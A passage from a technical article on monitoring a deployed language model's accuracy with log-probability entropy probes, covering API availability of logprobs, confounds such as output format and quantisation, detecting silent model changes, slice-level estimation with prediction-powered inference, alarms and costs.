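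Google introduced logprobs on Vertex AI in July 2025, with $k$ up to 20 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). By August 2026, the forum reply was that they "are no longer returned for 3.X models" and that this was intended. J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, but access on 2.5 models has been unreliable too. Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* and *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* reported that previously working requests to these models suddenly began to fail. Google's newer Interactions interface has no logprob settings, which a reply to LossFunctionary in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* also described as intended.

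The reply to J_Kvt gave no reason for the withdrawal. Security is a plausible reason, because researchers have used logprobs to recover prompts and to extract part of a proprietary model's weights.

Anthropic's entry comes from the documentation for a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's API call Claude. Anthropic refers developers to its own API for some other features the layer lacks, such as prompt caching, but offers no such alternative for logprobs.

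Operators who serve an open-weight model themselves have none of these problems. vLLM returns up to 20 logprobs per token by default. According to the forum thread *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?*, the operator can raise this limit to the whole vocabulary, but generation slows almost in proportion to the number of logprobs requested. Hugging Face's TGI server also returns token logprobs on request, according to a reply in *Add scores output from TGI*.

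The claim that most serving interfaces expose top-k logprobs is fair for open-weight server software but wrong for the leading commercial models. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tested nine models, all with open weights, so their results cover only models for which the method is still usable.

Missing logprobs can also go unnoticed. Gemini models return an error, but xAI and Anthropic silently ignore the request for logprobs. If the operator's software sums an empty list, the accumulated entropy is zero, and a probe trained on mathematics will probably treat the response as extremely confident. The software should mark the entropy as missing and leave the response out of the average.

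### What hidden reasoning removes

Commercial services usually hide the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. With OpenAI's GPT-6 models, turning reasoning on also removes the logprobs of the visible answer, so the operator has no entropy trace.

An entropy trace of the visible answer alone would be a poor substitute for one that includes the hidden chain of thought. Suppose a model's chain goes back and forth between 42 and 48 before settling on 42. In the visible answer, the model may then give "42" a probability of 0.999, which is an entropy of 0.008 nats if one other token has the rest. The entropy is the same whether 42 is right or wrong, because the uncertainty was in the hidden chain.

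Nearly all of a reasoning model's output is in its chain of thought, so the visible answer also lacks most of the length that gave accumulated entropy much of its predictive power on mathematics.

OpenAI reports how many reasoning tokens each response used. Since length alone predicted correctness well on MATH problems, this count might be a usable signal for models that return no logprobs. It would need separate testing on other tasks, where length was less reliable. Anthropic's compatibility layer leaves the breakdown of token counts empty.

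Turning reasoning off brings the logprobs back but changes the model that customers get. An operator could keep reasoning on for customers and send each prompt a second time with reasoning off, to collect a trace. That trace belongs to a different response, probably from a less accurate configuration. It may still show that a question is hard, but it requires a second request and can't reveal an error in the answer the customer received. The operator could also run the finished text through an open model and record that model's probabilities, as Shapiro and colleagues did with teacher forcing. These probabilities measure how predictable the text is to the open model, and the probe would have to learn from scratch how that relates to errors.

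Sampling is also biased in applications that use reasoning only for harder requests. These applications provide entropy data only for the easier requests, so the estimated accuracy of a slice will tend to be too high.

An operator who hosts a reasoning model can record its whole reasoning chain. Li and colleagues found that confidence was informative in some parts of the chain and useless or reversed in others, so it makes sense to compute separate profiles for the chain and the answer.

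### Tool calls and structured output

Many deployed models also call tools, meaning they write instructions for a program to carry out, such as a search of an order database. OpenAI's interface has one list of logprobs for the tokens of a message, another for the tokens of a refusal, and no list for tool calls. OpenAI's example of a tool call has no logprobs either, but its API request didn't enable them, so the example doesn't show whether they are available.

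Going by the documented fields, a model that makes ten tool calls and then writes a two-line summary leaves a trace only for the summary. If the model looked up the wrong customer's order, the summary would mostly copy what the database returned, so its entropy could be very low even though the answer is useless.

An operator with an open-weight model can get a better signal, because the model writes its tool calls as ordinary tokens. Most of these tokens are brackets and field names, which the model predicts easily. A separate profile for the argument values, such as the order number, would keep the predictable tokens from diluting the signal from those values.

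Structured output forces a response to follow a given format, usually a JSON schema (a list of named fields and the type of value each may hold). In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that GPT-5.1 returned nine logprobs for a plain reply to "Hello!" but an empty list when the request included a schema. The user saw the same problem with GPT-5.2, while GPT-4.1 returned logprobs with a schema. This is one user's report, but it is easy to check, and it matters because businesses often use schemas for routine classification that an operator would want to monitor.

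When a service does return logprobs for restricted output, they may come from before or after the restriction. In an example from Dong, Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies a restaurant review as positive, negative or neutral. The three labels have logprobs of −0.02, −4.82 and −5.63, or probabilities of 0.979, 0.008 and 0.004, which add up to 0.990. Probabilities calculated after ruling out every other output would add up to 1, so these seem to come from before the restriction. Dong presents the figures as an illustration, so they are weak evidence about Gemini, but an operator can apply the same check to any service.

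### Changes that move entropy but not accuracy

A probe learns how entropy relates to correctness for one model served in one way. Many ordinary changes to this setup alter the entropies without altering the share of correct answers, so the probe's accuracy estimate rises or falls even though the actual accuracy hasn't changed.

Answer format is the simplest example of something that can change entropy statistics without changing the answer. Suppose a typical answer has 40 tokens with a mean entropy of 0.20 nats, for a total of 8 nats. If the operator then asks for the same answer inside a JSON object, the punctuation and field names add 40 tokens with almost no entropy. The mean falls to about 0.10 nats and the lower percentiles also fall, while the sum barely changes and the maximum stays the same. A probe that relies on the mean will raise its accuracy estimate for every slice that uses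 the new format.

The system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, can have similar effects. An instruction to use fixed phrases lowers entropy by removing harmless choices of wording, while an instruction to write in a lively style adds such choices and raises it.

A tighter length limit can raise the accuracy estimate when it should lower it. The limit cuts off long responses, which reduces their accumulated entropy, and the probe associates lower accumulated entropy with success. But the cut-off answers are more likely to be incomplete. OpenAI marks them with a finish reason of "length", so the operator can find them without using entropy.

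A new temperature can also move the estimate, because it changes processed logprobs directly and raw ones through the text the server draws.

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory and money, which slightly changes every raw score. If it shrinks the gap between the scores of two competing tokens from 2 to 1.8, the entropy at that step rises from 0.37 to 0.41 nats. A server that always picks the likelier token still picks the same one, so accuracy at that step doesn't change.

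A provider could also quantise a hosted model without telling anyone, or switch to a lighter model when traffic is heavy. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* raises both possibilities. Switching models would make slices especially confusing to compare, because customers who mostly use the service at peak times would get a different model from everyone else.

Finally, the same request to the same model can return slightly different logprobs. A server processes requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch affect how the calculations are rounded. Successive requests may also go to different processors. The researchers tracked GPT-4.1's logprobs for two weeks in August 2025 and found that they fluctuated around stable averages. Such random fluctuations mostly cancel out over a slice of several hundred responses, but lasting differences remain, for example when one region's traffic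 always runs on a different type of processor.

### Detecting a changed model from its log-probabilities

Logprob tracking can detect some of these changes. The user repeatedly sends the same short prompt and asks for one token of output with its top-k logprobs. To compare two periods, the method calculates each token's average logprob in the first period, $\bar a_i^{(1)}$, and in the second, $\bar a_i^{(2)}$. It then averages the absolute differences over all $n$ tokens that appeared in either period:

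$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

If one token's average moves from −0.30 to −0.40 and another's from −1.50 to −1.30, $S$ is 0.15. A token missing from one response's top-k list gets the lowest logprob on that list, since its true value can't be higher.

Logprobs fluctuate, so the two periods would differ somewhat even if nothing had changed. The method pools the responses from both periods, splits them at random into two groups many times and recalculates $S$ for each split. If only three of 1,000 random splits give a value as large as the observed one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

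The researchers tested this on 290 altered versions of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They altered the models by fine-tuning them, adding random noise to their weights or deleting some weights. Each test compared ten responses from the original with ten from the altered version. AUROC here is the chance that an altered model gets a higher score than an unaltered one.

| Method | AUROC | 95% interval | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
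|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Comparison of response texts | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. The first two intervals overlap considerably, so logprob tracking's clearest advantage over the algebra test in this comparison is its lower price. Logprob tracking was also much better at finding small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, whereas the algebra test needed one in 16 and the text comparison one in two. It could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, was hard for all three methods to detect.

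The researchers then queried 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which customers might have expected to be the most stable. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

These counts leave out small changes. To avoid false alarms, the researchers reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A value of 1.0 is a large shift, since if every token's logprob moved by 1.0, each probability would change by a factor of 2.7. A provider could have lightly fine-tuned a model without the researchers reporting a change, even though the laboratory test would have detected it.

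Nobody confirmed the suspected changes. When the researchers asked about earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

A confirmed change would still not be evidence that accuracy had fallen. On one endpoint at the provider Chutes, the tokens' text changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, so it would not have changed at that step. The method also does not distinguish a new model from new hardware. It can miss a change that affects accuracy, for instance if a provider makes the model end its responses earlier without changing the first token.

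Accuracy can also fall while the model stays the same, because users start asking harder questions or a company's help pages go out of date. Slice estimates depend on both the traffic and the model, but the tracking prompt never varies, so changes in traffic don't affect the tracking result. If a slice estimate drops while the tracking result stays flat, a different mix of requests is a more likely cause than a new model.

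An operator can also detect changes to the application's own system prompt and settings by sending them with the tracking prompt. Sending the letter "x" alone would miss a colleague's edit to the instructions. But tracking also needs logprobs, so it is unavailable for the same commercial models as the probe.

### What to log with each response

OpenAI's interface has a field called the system fingerprint, which identifies the configuration of the servers behind a model. By October 2026 OpenAI had deprecated it, and in Anthropic's compatibility layer it is always empty. An operator therefore has to put together a description of the serving configuration from other fields:

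| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Provider, endpoint and the model version named in the response | The name in the request may be an alias that points to a newer model later |
| Service tier named in the response | It can differ from the one requested |
| Reasoning effort and number of reasoning tokens | Turning reasoning on can remove the trace |
| Temperature, top-p, penalties and token limit | They change the text, and sometimes the logprobs |
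| Versions of the system prompt, chat template, tool list and output schema | Each can change entropy in every response |
| Finish reason | It separates complete answers from cut-off ones and tool calls |
| Number of logprobs requested and returned, and the tail mass | A drop from 20 to five changes the truncated entropy |
| Time, response ID and latest tracking result | They help to date a silent change |
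| On the operator's own servers: weights file, quantisation, software version, processor type and logprob setting | These replace the provider's version name |

Commercial services already return many of these fields. OpenAI's responses include the model, service tier, finish reason and token counts, and Google Cloud's include a model version, creation time and response ID. The operator's own software has to supply the prompt and schema versions.

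Storing 20 logprobs per token takes 10,000 values for a 500-token response. Keeping only the truncated entropy, the tail mass and the probability of the twentieth token for each position reduces this to 1,500. The operator can save the full lists for a small random sample in case the formula changes.

OpenAI returns a placeholder logprob of −9999 when the sampled token is outside the 20 most likely. In a 200-token response, one such value raises the mean negative log-likelihood by about 50, when typical values are below 1. The software should replace the placeholder with the logprob of the twentieth most likely token, which is the highest value the missing logprob could have.

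The operator should store the same fields with the probe's training data, so that they can check whether a new response comes from the configuration the probe was trained on and, if not, which fields differ. If the configuration has changed, the operator can label a few hundred responses from the new one and check whether the old probe's average prediction still matches the share of those responses that are correct.

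## Decisions the estimates can support in production

An operator with a trained probe could use slice estimates to choose which slices people should inspect, report an accuracy level, or raise an alarm when accuracy falls. The operator could also accept or block individual responses based on the probe's prediction for each one. These uses tolerate different errors, so a probe can be good enough for one and useless for another.

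### Choosing which slices to inspect

An inspection list only has to put the worst slices near the top, so a constant offset or the compression caused by label shift does no harm. Biases that differ between slices, however, can put them in the wrong order. If these biases are independent and have a standard deviation of eight percentage points, the probe correctly ranks two slices whose true accuracies differ by 20 points 96 per cent of the time. When the true difference is five points, it does so only 67 per cent of the time.

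Ranking has the best evidence of the four uses. When Memoli Buffa and Del Corro trained probes on GSM8K and OlympiadBench, the correlation between estimated and true accuracy on the other eight benchmarks was between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model. But their ten benchmarks are easy to rank because they differ so much in difficulty. Average accuracy across the models was 11 per cent on one of them, LiveMathBench, and more than 60 per cent on GSM8K. A support assistant's accuracy might be between 75 and 95 per cent on every slice, which would make the slices harder to rank. On open-ended conversations, the estimates tracked the judge's ranking closely for only four of the nine models.

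A mistake in the ranking usually just means that a reviewer spends an hour on a slice where the model is accurate. A slice full of confident errors is more worrying, because it could stay at the bottom of the list for months. An operator can guard against this by choosing some of the slices to inspect, perhaps one in five, at random.

### How slices are formed and how large they need to be

The easiest slices come from metadata the service already records, such as customer, product or language. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, recommend choosing slices to suit the question instead of combining all available metadata. Tags may overlap, so a German question about an invoice can count towards both "German" and "invoices". A separate slice for German invoices makes sense only if someone needs that figure. Combining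 10 languages, 20 topics and 50 customers would create 10,000 slices, most of them nearly empty.

If prompts have no topic labels, the operator can group them by meaning. In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) did this for datasets without categories. They converted each question into an embedding and applied k-means clustering, which assigns every item to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its items and repeats. They chose the number of clusters with a score that compares each item's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the next nearest one, then merged the small clusters.

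For monitoring, the operator should keep the cluster centres fixed and assign new prompts to them. Reclustering each month would move questions between slices, so a slice's accuracy could change even if no answer had become better or worse.

Small slices are noisy even if people check every response. The table shows the sampling error, in percentage points, for a slice where the model is right 80 per cent of the time in the long run:

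| Responses checked | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.0 | ±16 |
| 100 | 4.0 | ±8 |
| 400 | 2.0 | ±4 |
| 5,000 | 0.6 | ±1 |

The probe's average prediction is less noisy, because predictions usually vary less than outcomes of 0 and 1. If the predictions in a slice have a standard deviation of 0.15, the average of 25 predictions has a standard error of three percentage points, not counting the probe's bias.

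Noise also distorts any list of the worst slices. If an operator checks 100 responses in each of fifty slices that are all 80 per cent accurate, the lowest result will typically be about 71 per cent. The operator should therefore check a fresh sample from the lowest-scoring slice before acting on it.

### Reporting an accuracy level

The estimates support a statement such as "82 per cent of our tax answers are correct" only if their bias on that slice is small. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro measured average errors of 3 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model, with probes trained on GSM8K and OlympiadBench, and 9 to 19 points with probes trained on MATH and SciBench. An uncorrected estimate of 82 per cent is therefore poor evidence that a slice meets an 80 per cent target.

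As with judge scores, prediction-powered inference can remove the bias. If $\bar q_{\text{all}}$ is the average prediction over the slice, and people label a random sample of $n$ responses with predictions $q_i$ and outcomes $y_i$, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar q_{\text{all}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - q_i)$$

Suppose the probe's average prediction for a slice of 5,000 responses is 0.72. People label a random sample of 100 and find 62 correct, while the probe's average prediction for the same 100 is 0.71. The probe is 0.09 too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for the slice is 0.72 − 0.09 = 0.63.

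The same estimate can be written as 0.62 + (0.72 − 0.71). The labels provide nearly all of the information, and the probe adds only 0.01 because its predictions suggest that the sample was slightly harder than the slice as a whole.

The formula has a tuned version that multiplies this adjustment by a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar y_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(\bar q_{\text{all}} - \bar q_{\text{labelled}})$$

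A weight of 1 gives the plain version and a weight of 0 ignores the probe. The best weight depends on how closely the predictions follow the outcomes, which the operator can estimate from the labelled sample. Tuning the weight matters because the plain version can be less precise than using no probe. In this example, if the predictions have a correlation of 0.4 with the outcomes but a standard deviation of 0.45, the plain estimate has a standard error above 0.05, compared with 0.048 for the labels alone.

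Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive how much the tuned version helps. When there are far more unlabelled responses than labelled ones, it multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. For an accuracy of 0.63, the standard errors are

$$\text{labels alone: } \sqrt{\frac{0.63 \times 0.37}{100}} = 0.048, \qquad \text{with the probe: } 0.048 \times \sqrt{1-0.4^2} = 0.044$$

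With the probe and 100 labels, the 95 per cent interval for accuracy is about 0.54 to 0.72. The operator would need $100/(1-0.16)$, or about 119, labels to get the same precision without the probe, so the probe saves about 19 labels.

The labelled responses must be a random sample of the slice from the same period, and must not include responses the probe trained on. A probe usually fits its training data too well, which would make the correction too small. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) presents GLIDE, a software library for these methods. It recommends at least 50 labels per slice for the usual intervals, and intervals based on repeated resampling of the data when there are fewer.

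### Why good slice averages save few labels

This calculation uses the correlation between predictions and outcomes within the slice. A probe that predicted 0.63 for every response would get the slice average exactly right but have a correlation of zero, so it would save no labels. Many of Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's probes were similar in that they estimated slice accuracy well but ranked individual responses poorly.

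The table converts AUROC into labels saved for a slice with 63 per cent accuracy. It assumes that the predictions for correct and for incorrect responses form two bell curves of equal width:

| AUROC within the slice | Correlation | 100 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.60 | 0.17 | 103 |
| 0.75 | 0.42 | 121 |
| 0.90 | 0.66 | 177 |

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues extend the method to several signals and find the best weight for each signal in each slice. Their formula also depends on how much of the variation in correctness the signals explain within the slice. They report efficiency gains of 2.7 to 11 times on eight benchmarks. Their signals included judge scores and comparisons with other models' answers, so an entropy probe alone would probably achieve much smaller gains.

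If the operator measures the bias on a few slices and subtracts it from all of them, the results will be biased whenever the error differs between slices, as Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*. They also prove that, with enough labels, using other slices' labels to rescale or shift the predictions adds nothing to the tuned method. A shift cancels out because it affects both averages in the adjustment, and the weight $\lambda$ already accounts for rescaling. Other slices are useful only for learning a curved relation between predictions and outcomes. The operator can fit that curve on other slices, apply it to the predictions for the slice of interest, and then correct the result with that slice's own labels.

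Good slice averages are more useful in a different method. Fogliato and colleagues use empirical Bayes estimation, which takes a weighted average of the labelled accuracy in a slice, $\bar y$, and a predicted accuracy, $\hat f$:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + A}\,\hat f + \frac{A}{\sigma^2 + A}\,\bar y$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the sampling variance of the labelled accuracy, and $A$ is the typical squared error of the predictions across slices. Suppose the predicted accuracy is 0.75, predictions are typically off by eight percentage points, and 15 of 25 labelled responses are correct. The sampling variance is 0.0096 and $A$ is 0.0064, so the prediction gets 60 per cent of the weight and the estimate is 0.69. With 400 labels and 60 per cent of them correct, the prediction gets nine per cent of the weight and the estimate is 0.61.

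On multiple-choice datasets, this method's mean squared error was about 30 per cent lower than that of the labels alone and 20 per cent lower than that of the predictions alone. The predictions came from a regression whose features included the model's confidence scores. Removing those scores was one of the two changes that hurt the regression most, which suggests that confidence carries useful information about whole slices.

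Empirical Bayes, unlike prediction-powered inference, leaves some bias in the estimate. If a small slice contains unusually many confident errors, the probe predicts too high an accuracy, and the formula pulls the slice's estimate towards that prediction. An operator might accept this bias for an internal dashboard with hundreds of small slices but not for a figure promised to a customer.

### Raising an alarm when accuracy falls

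A five-point fall in accuracy is smaller than the typical error of a slice estimate. Even with the better of Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's two training sets, the average error was at least seven points for eight of the nine models.

This comparison is too pessimistic if the bias of each slice is stable. Suppose the estimate for a slice is always eight points too high. If true accuracy falls from 80 to 75 per cent, the estimate falls from 88 to 83, and the bias cancels when the operator compares the slice with its own past. Random noise would also be small. With 5,000 responses a month and predictions with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the monthly change is 0.4 points.

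However, the cause of a fall in accuracy may also change the estimate's bias. Harder questions will probably raise entropy, but the estimate may fall by less than accuracy does. With the compression in the earlier label-shift example, a five-point fall in accuracy would lower the estimate by only about 1.25 points. If the company's help pages go out of date, accuracy can fall without any change in entropy. A new output format can change the estimate while accuracy stays the same.

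Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's experiments don't test whether the bias is stable enough, because they compare different benchmarks or categories, not one slice at different times. A direct test would be to label random samples from the same slices every month and plot the change in estimated accuracy against the change in measured accuracy. Points close to a line with a slope of 1 would show that the bias cancels.

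Such a test needs many labels if the changes are small. For an 80 per cent chance of detection and a five per cent chance of a false alarm, Chen and colleagues' formula gives about 1,090 labels in each month to detect a fall in accuracy from 80 to 75 per cent between two months, or 920 with a probe whose correlation is 0.4. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent takes only about 80 labels a month. It would therefore take fewer labels to start with large, deliberate changes on a test copy of the service, such as a weaker model, a missing help page or a harder mix of questions, and see which of them the estimate tracks.

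Repeated checks also increase the chance of a false alarm. If an operator checks one slice every week with a five per cent chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 93 per cent. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue that a monitor should allow continuous checking without more false alarms, and that it should ignore shifts that don't harm performance. Their method computes a lower bound on the running error rate that is valid at all times simultaneously, and raises an alarm when this bound exceeds a chosen limit.

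Podkopaev and Ramdas's method needs true labels for at least some responses. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine a few labels with many predictions. They tested this on a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled questions per step. They added harder questions from step 200, and the error rate passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 530 with labels alone and step 500 with predictions added. It came at step 450 when a stronger model, GPT-4.1, supplied the predictions.

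Those predictions came from other language models, which cost money to run. In a test on images, Zhang, Cai and colleagues instead used the monitored model's own confidence, which is closer to an entropy probe. The alarm came at step 760 instead of 790. In a related image test, a monitor without labels raised no alarm during the experiment, although the error rate had passed the limit. The predictions therefore made detection slightly faster, but detection relied mostly on the labels. The default settings allowed a 25 per cent chance of a false alarm, and lowering that chance would make every method slower.

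Merad and colleagues warn that monitors based on a running average react slowly after a long stable period. Suppose the error rate has been 20 per cent for 50 weeks and then jumps to 30 per cent. The running average takes 13 weeks to pass 22 per cent, compared with three weeks if the stable period had lasted only ten. Averaging over a recent window fixes this. Merad and colleagues' monitors also need about 50 labels per batch, which is a harder constraint. Checking fifty slices weekly would require 2,500 labels a week.

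*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2026) describes a test that can gain power even from inaccurate predictions and small amounts of unlabelled data. To detect a change in accuracy, the test tracks the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets that accuracy has changed, and it raises an alarm when the gambler has multiplied the initial stake by 20. If accuracy hasn't changed, the chance of this ever happening is at most five per cent. This use of the test assumes label shift, so a new prompt that changes the entropy of correct answers could set off a false alarm.

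### Accepting or blocking single responses

A decision about a single response can't rely on averaging, so it needs a probe that separates correct from incorrect responses well. Suppose a model is right 80 per cent of the time, and the operator sets a threshold that flags 70 per cent of wrong answers and 20 per cent of right ones. This corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.83, which is good for an entropy signal. Out of 1,000 responses, the probe flags 140 wrong answers and 160 right ones. Blocking all 300 raises accuracy from 80 per cent to 91 per cent among the responses that users receive, but more than half of the blocked answers were correct, and users still receive 60 wrong ones.

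A flag is more useful for sending a response to a second check, such as a judge model or a person. In this example, checking 30 per cent of the responses would find 70 per cent of the errors. The threshold needs testing on each kind of request, because accepted answers can be less accurate on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones.

No threshold on entropy can catch errors that the model makes with high confidence. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) demonstrates this with artificial sequences of token probabilities. A monitor that compared each token's logprob with the model's entropy detected only 42 per cent of the sequences in which a model confidently repeated itself, and raised false alarms on 63 per cent of the healthy ones. These rates are a poor guide to real traffic, because the sequences were designed to expose the weakness and the monitor was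 not a trained probe. But the same kind of failure can occur in real traffic, so where one wrong answer could cause serious harm, low entropy is not enough reason to skip other checks.

### Checking the probe before and during use

There is no standard procedure for this kind of validation. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, quotes repeated calls from practitioners for guidance on monitoring methods. But the methods above suggest a workable procedure.

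The operator first labels responses from slices of varying difficulty, all produced with the current serving configuration. The operator then holds out some whole slices and the most recent month from the training data. Splitting individual responses at random would make the test too easy, because the probe would have been trained on similar requests.

Two plots show whether the probe is calibrated. The first groups responses by their predicted probability of being correct and shows the share correct in each group. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends such reliability diagrams on held-out data for language models that label text. The second plots estimated accuracy against labelled accuracy, with one point for each held-out slice. These points will scatter even if the probe is perfect, because with 100 labels per slice and 80 per cent accuracy, sampling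 noise alone produces an MAE of about three percentage points.

The probe should also beat simple baselines. The simplest predicts the overall accuracy for every slice. If five slices have accuracies of 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90 per cent, predicting 80 for all of them has an MAE of six points. A probe with an MAE of eight points would be less accurate than this baseline, even though eight points would be a good result in Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's tests. Other useful baselines are the slice's last labelled accuracy, a probe that uses only response length, and ATC with a single statistic.

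In production, the operator needs both a fixed audit set of prompts with known answers and fresh random samples of current traffic. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends rerunning the audit set whenever the provider, model version, numerical precision or decoding settings change, and pausing or reverting the change if reliability falls noticeably. The random samples can reveal changes in what users ask, which the audit set can't do because its prompts stay the same.

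A sample of 100 labels from one slice reveals a change in the probe's bias only if the change is about ten points or more. Pooling such samples from 20 slices gives the average bias to within about two points, which is enough to detect when a new configuration has shifted every estimate.

Statistical tests on the unlabelled data can show when it is worth labelling more responses. According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), monitoring tools commonly use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for continuous values and the population stability index for categories. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, such as those of mean entropy in March and April. The population stability index compares category shares, such as the proportion of responses on each topic. With 5,000 responses a month, a gap of three percentage points is statistically significant in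 the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, but the shift may have no effect on accuracy. A significant result is therefore a reason to label some responses, but is not enough evidence to report that accuracy has fallen.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| New model version, prompt, precision or sampling settings | Run the audit set again and label new traffic before using the estimates |
| Entropy profiles or topics differ from the training data | Label a random sample from the affected slices |
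| Predictions and labels differ by more than an agreed tolerance | Withdraw the affected figures and retrain the probe |
| A new slice appears | Use it only for ranking until it has about 50 labels |

*The Dice Roll Method* cites evidence that ChatGPT's accuracy and style changed without any change in the version name, so the operator should also repeat these checks on a schedule, for example every quarter.

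### The cost compared with judging a sample

The cost of a judge model doesn't have to grow in proportion to traffic, because the judge can score a random sample of responses, and the sample's precision depends almost entirely on its size. A random sample of 500 responses from a slice estimates the judge's average verdict on the whole slice with a standard error of at most 2.2 percentage points, whether the slice has 5,000 responses or five million.

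Merad and colleagues estimate that expert review in fields such as law and medicine costs several dollars per item, while a judge model's verdict costs cents. The table uses invented prices in those ranges, $3 per expert label and one cent per verdict. The service has fifty slices, each with 5,000 responses per month.

| Method | Items scored per month | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model scores everything | 250,000 | $2,500 |
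| Judge model scores 500 per slice | 25,000 | $250 |
| Experts label 100 per slice | 5,000 | $15,000 |
| Entropy probe, already trained | 250,000 | Almost nothing |

The judge's average is also biased and needs correcting with expert labels. Merad and colleagues tested a judge on 568 conversations that experts had labelled as safe or risky. The judge overestimated the share of risky conversations by 13 percentage points, and its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' labels. Combining 100 expert labels with the judge's verdicts gave an estimate as precise as 143 to 157 expert labels would give alone.

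If a judge has the same correlation on the fifty slices and scores 500 responses in each, including the 100 with expert labels, those 100 labels give about the same precision as 139 would alone. This saves 1,950 expert labels a month, or $5,850, for $250 of judging. An entropy probe with a correlation of 0.4 saves about 950 labels, or $2,850, and costs almost nothing beyond its training labels. Both are worthwhile at these prices, and GLIDE can combine several signals in one estimate. But if the operator can afford only a few hundred dollars of judging, a sample of the judge's verdicts adds more to the estimate than the probe does.

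The probe's main cost advantage is that it covers every response. If a customer complains, the operator can immediately compute an estimate from all 300 of that customer's questions, whereas a ten per cent judged sample would include only about 30 of them. The advantage grows with the number of slices, since judging 500 responses in each of 5,000 slices would cost $25,000 a month. At that scale, it would make sense to rank all the slices by entropy, judge samples from the lowest-ranked ones and a few random others, and reserve expert labels for figures that somebody will act on.
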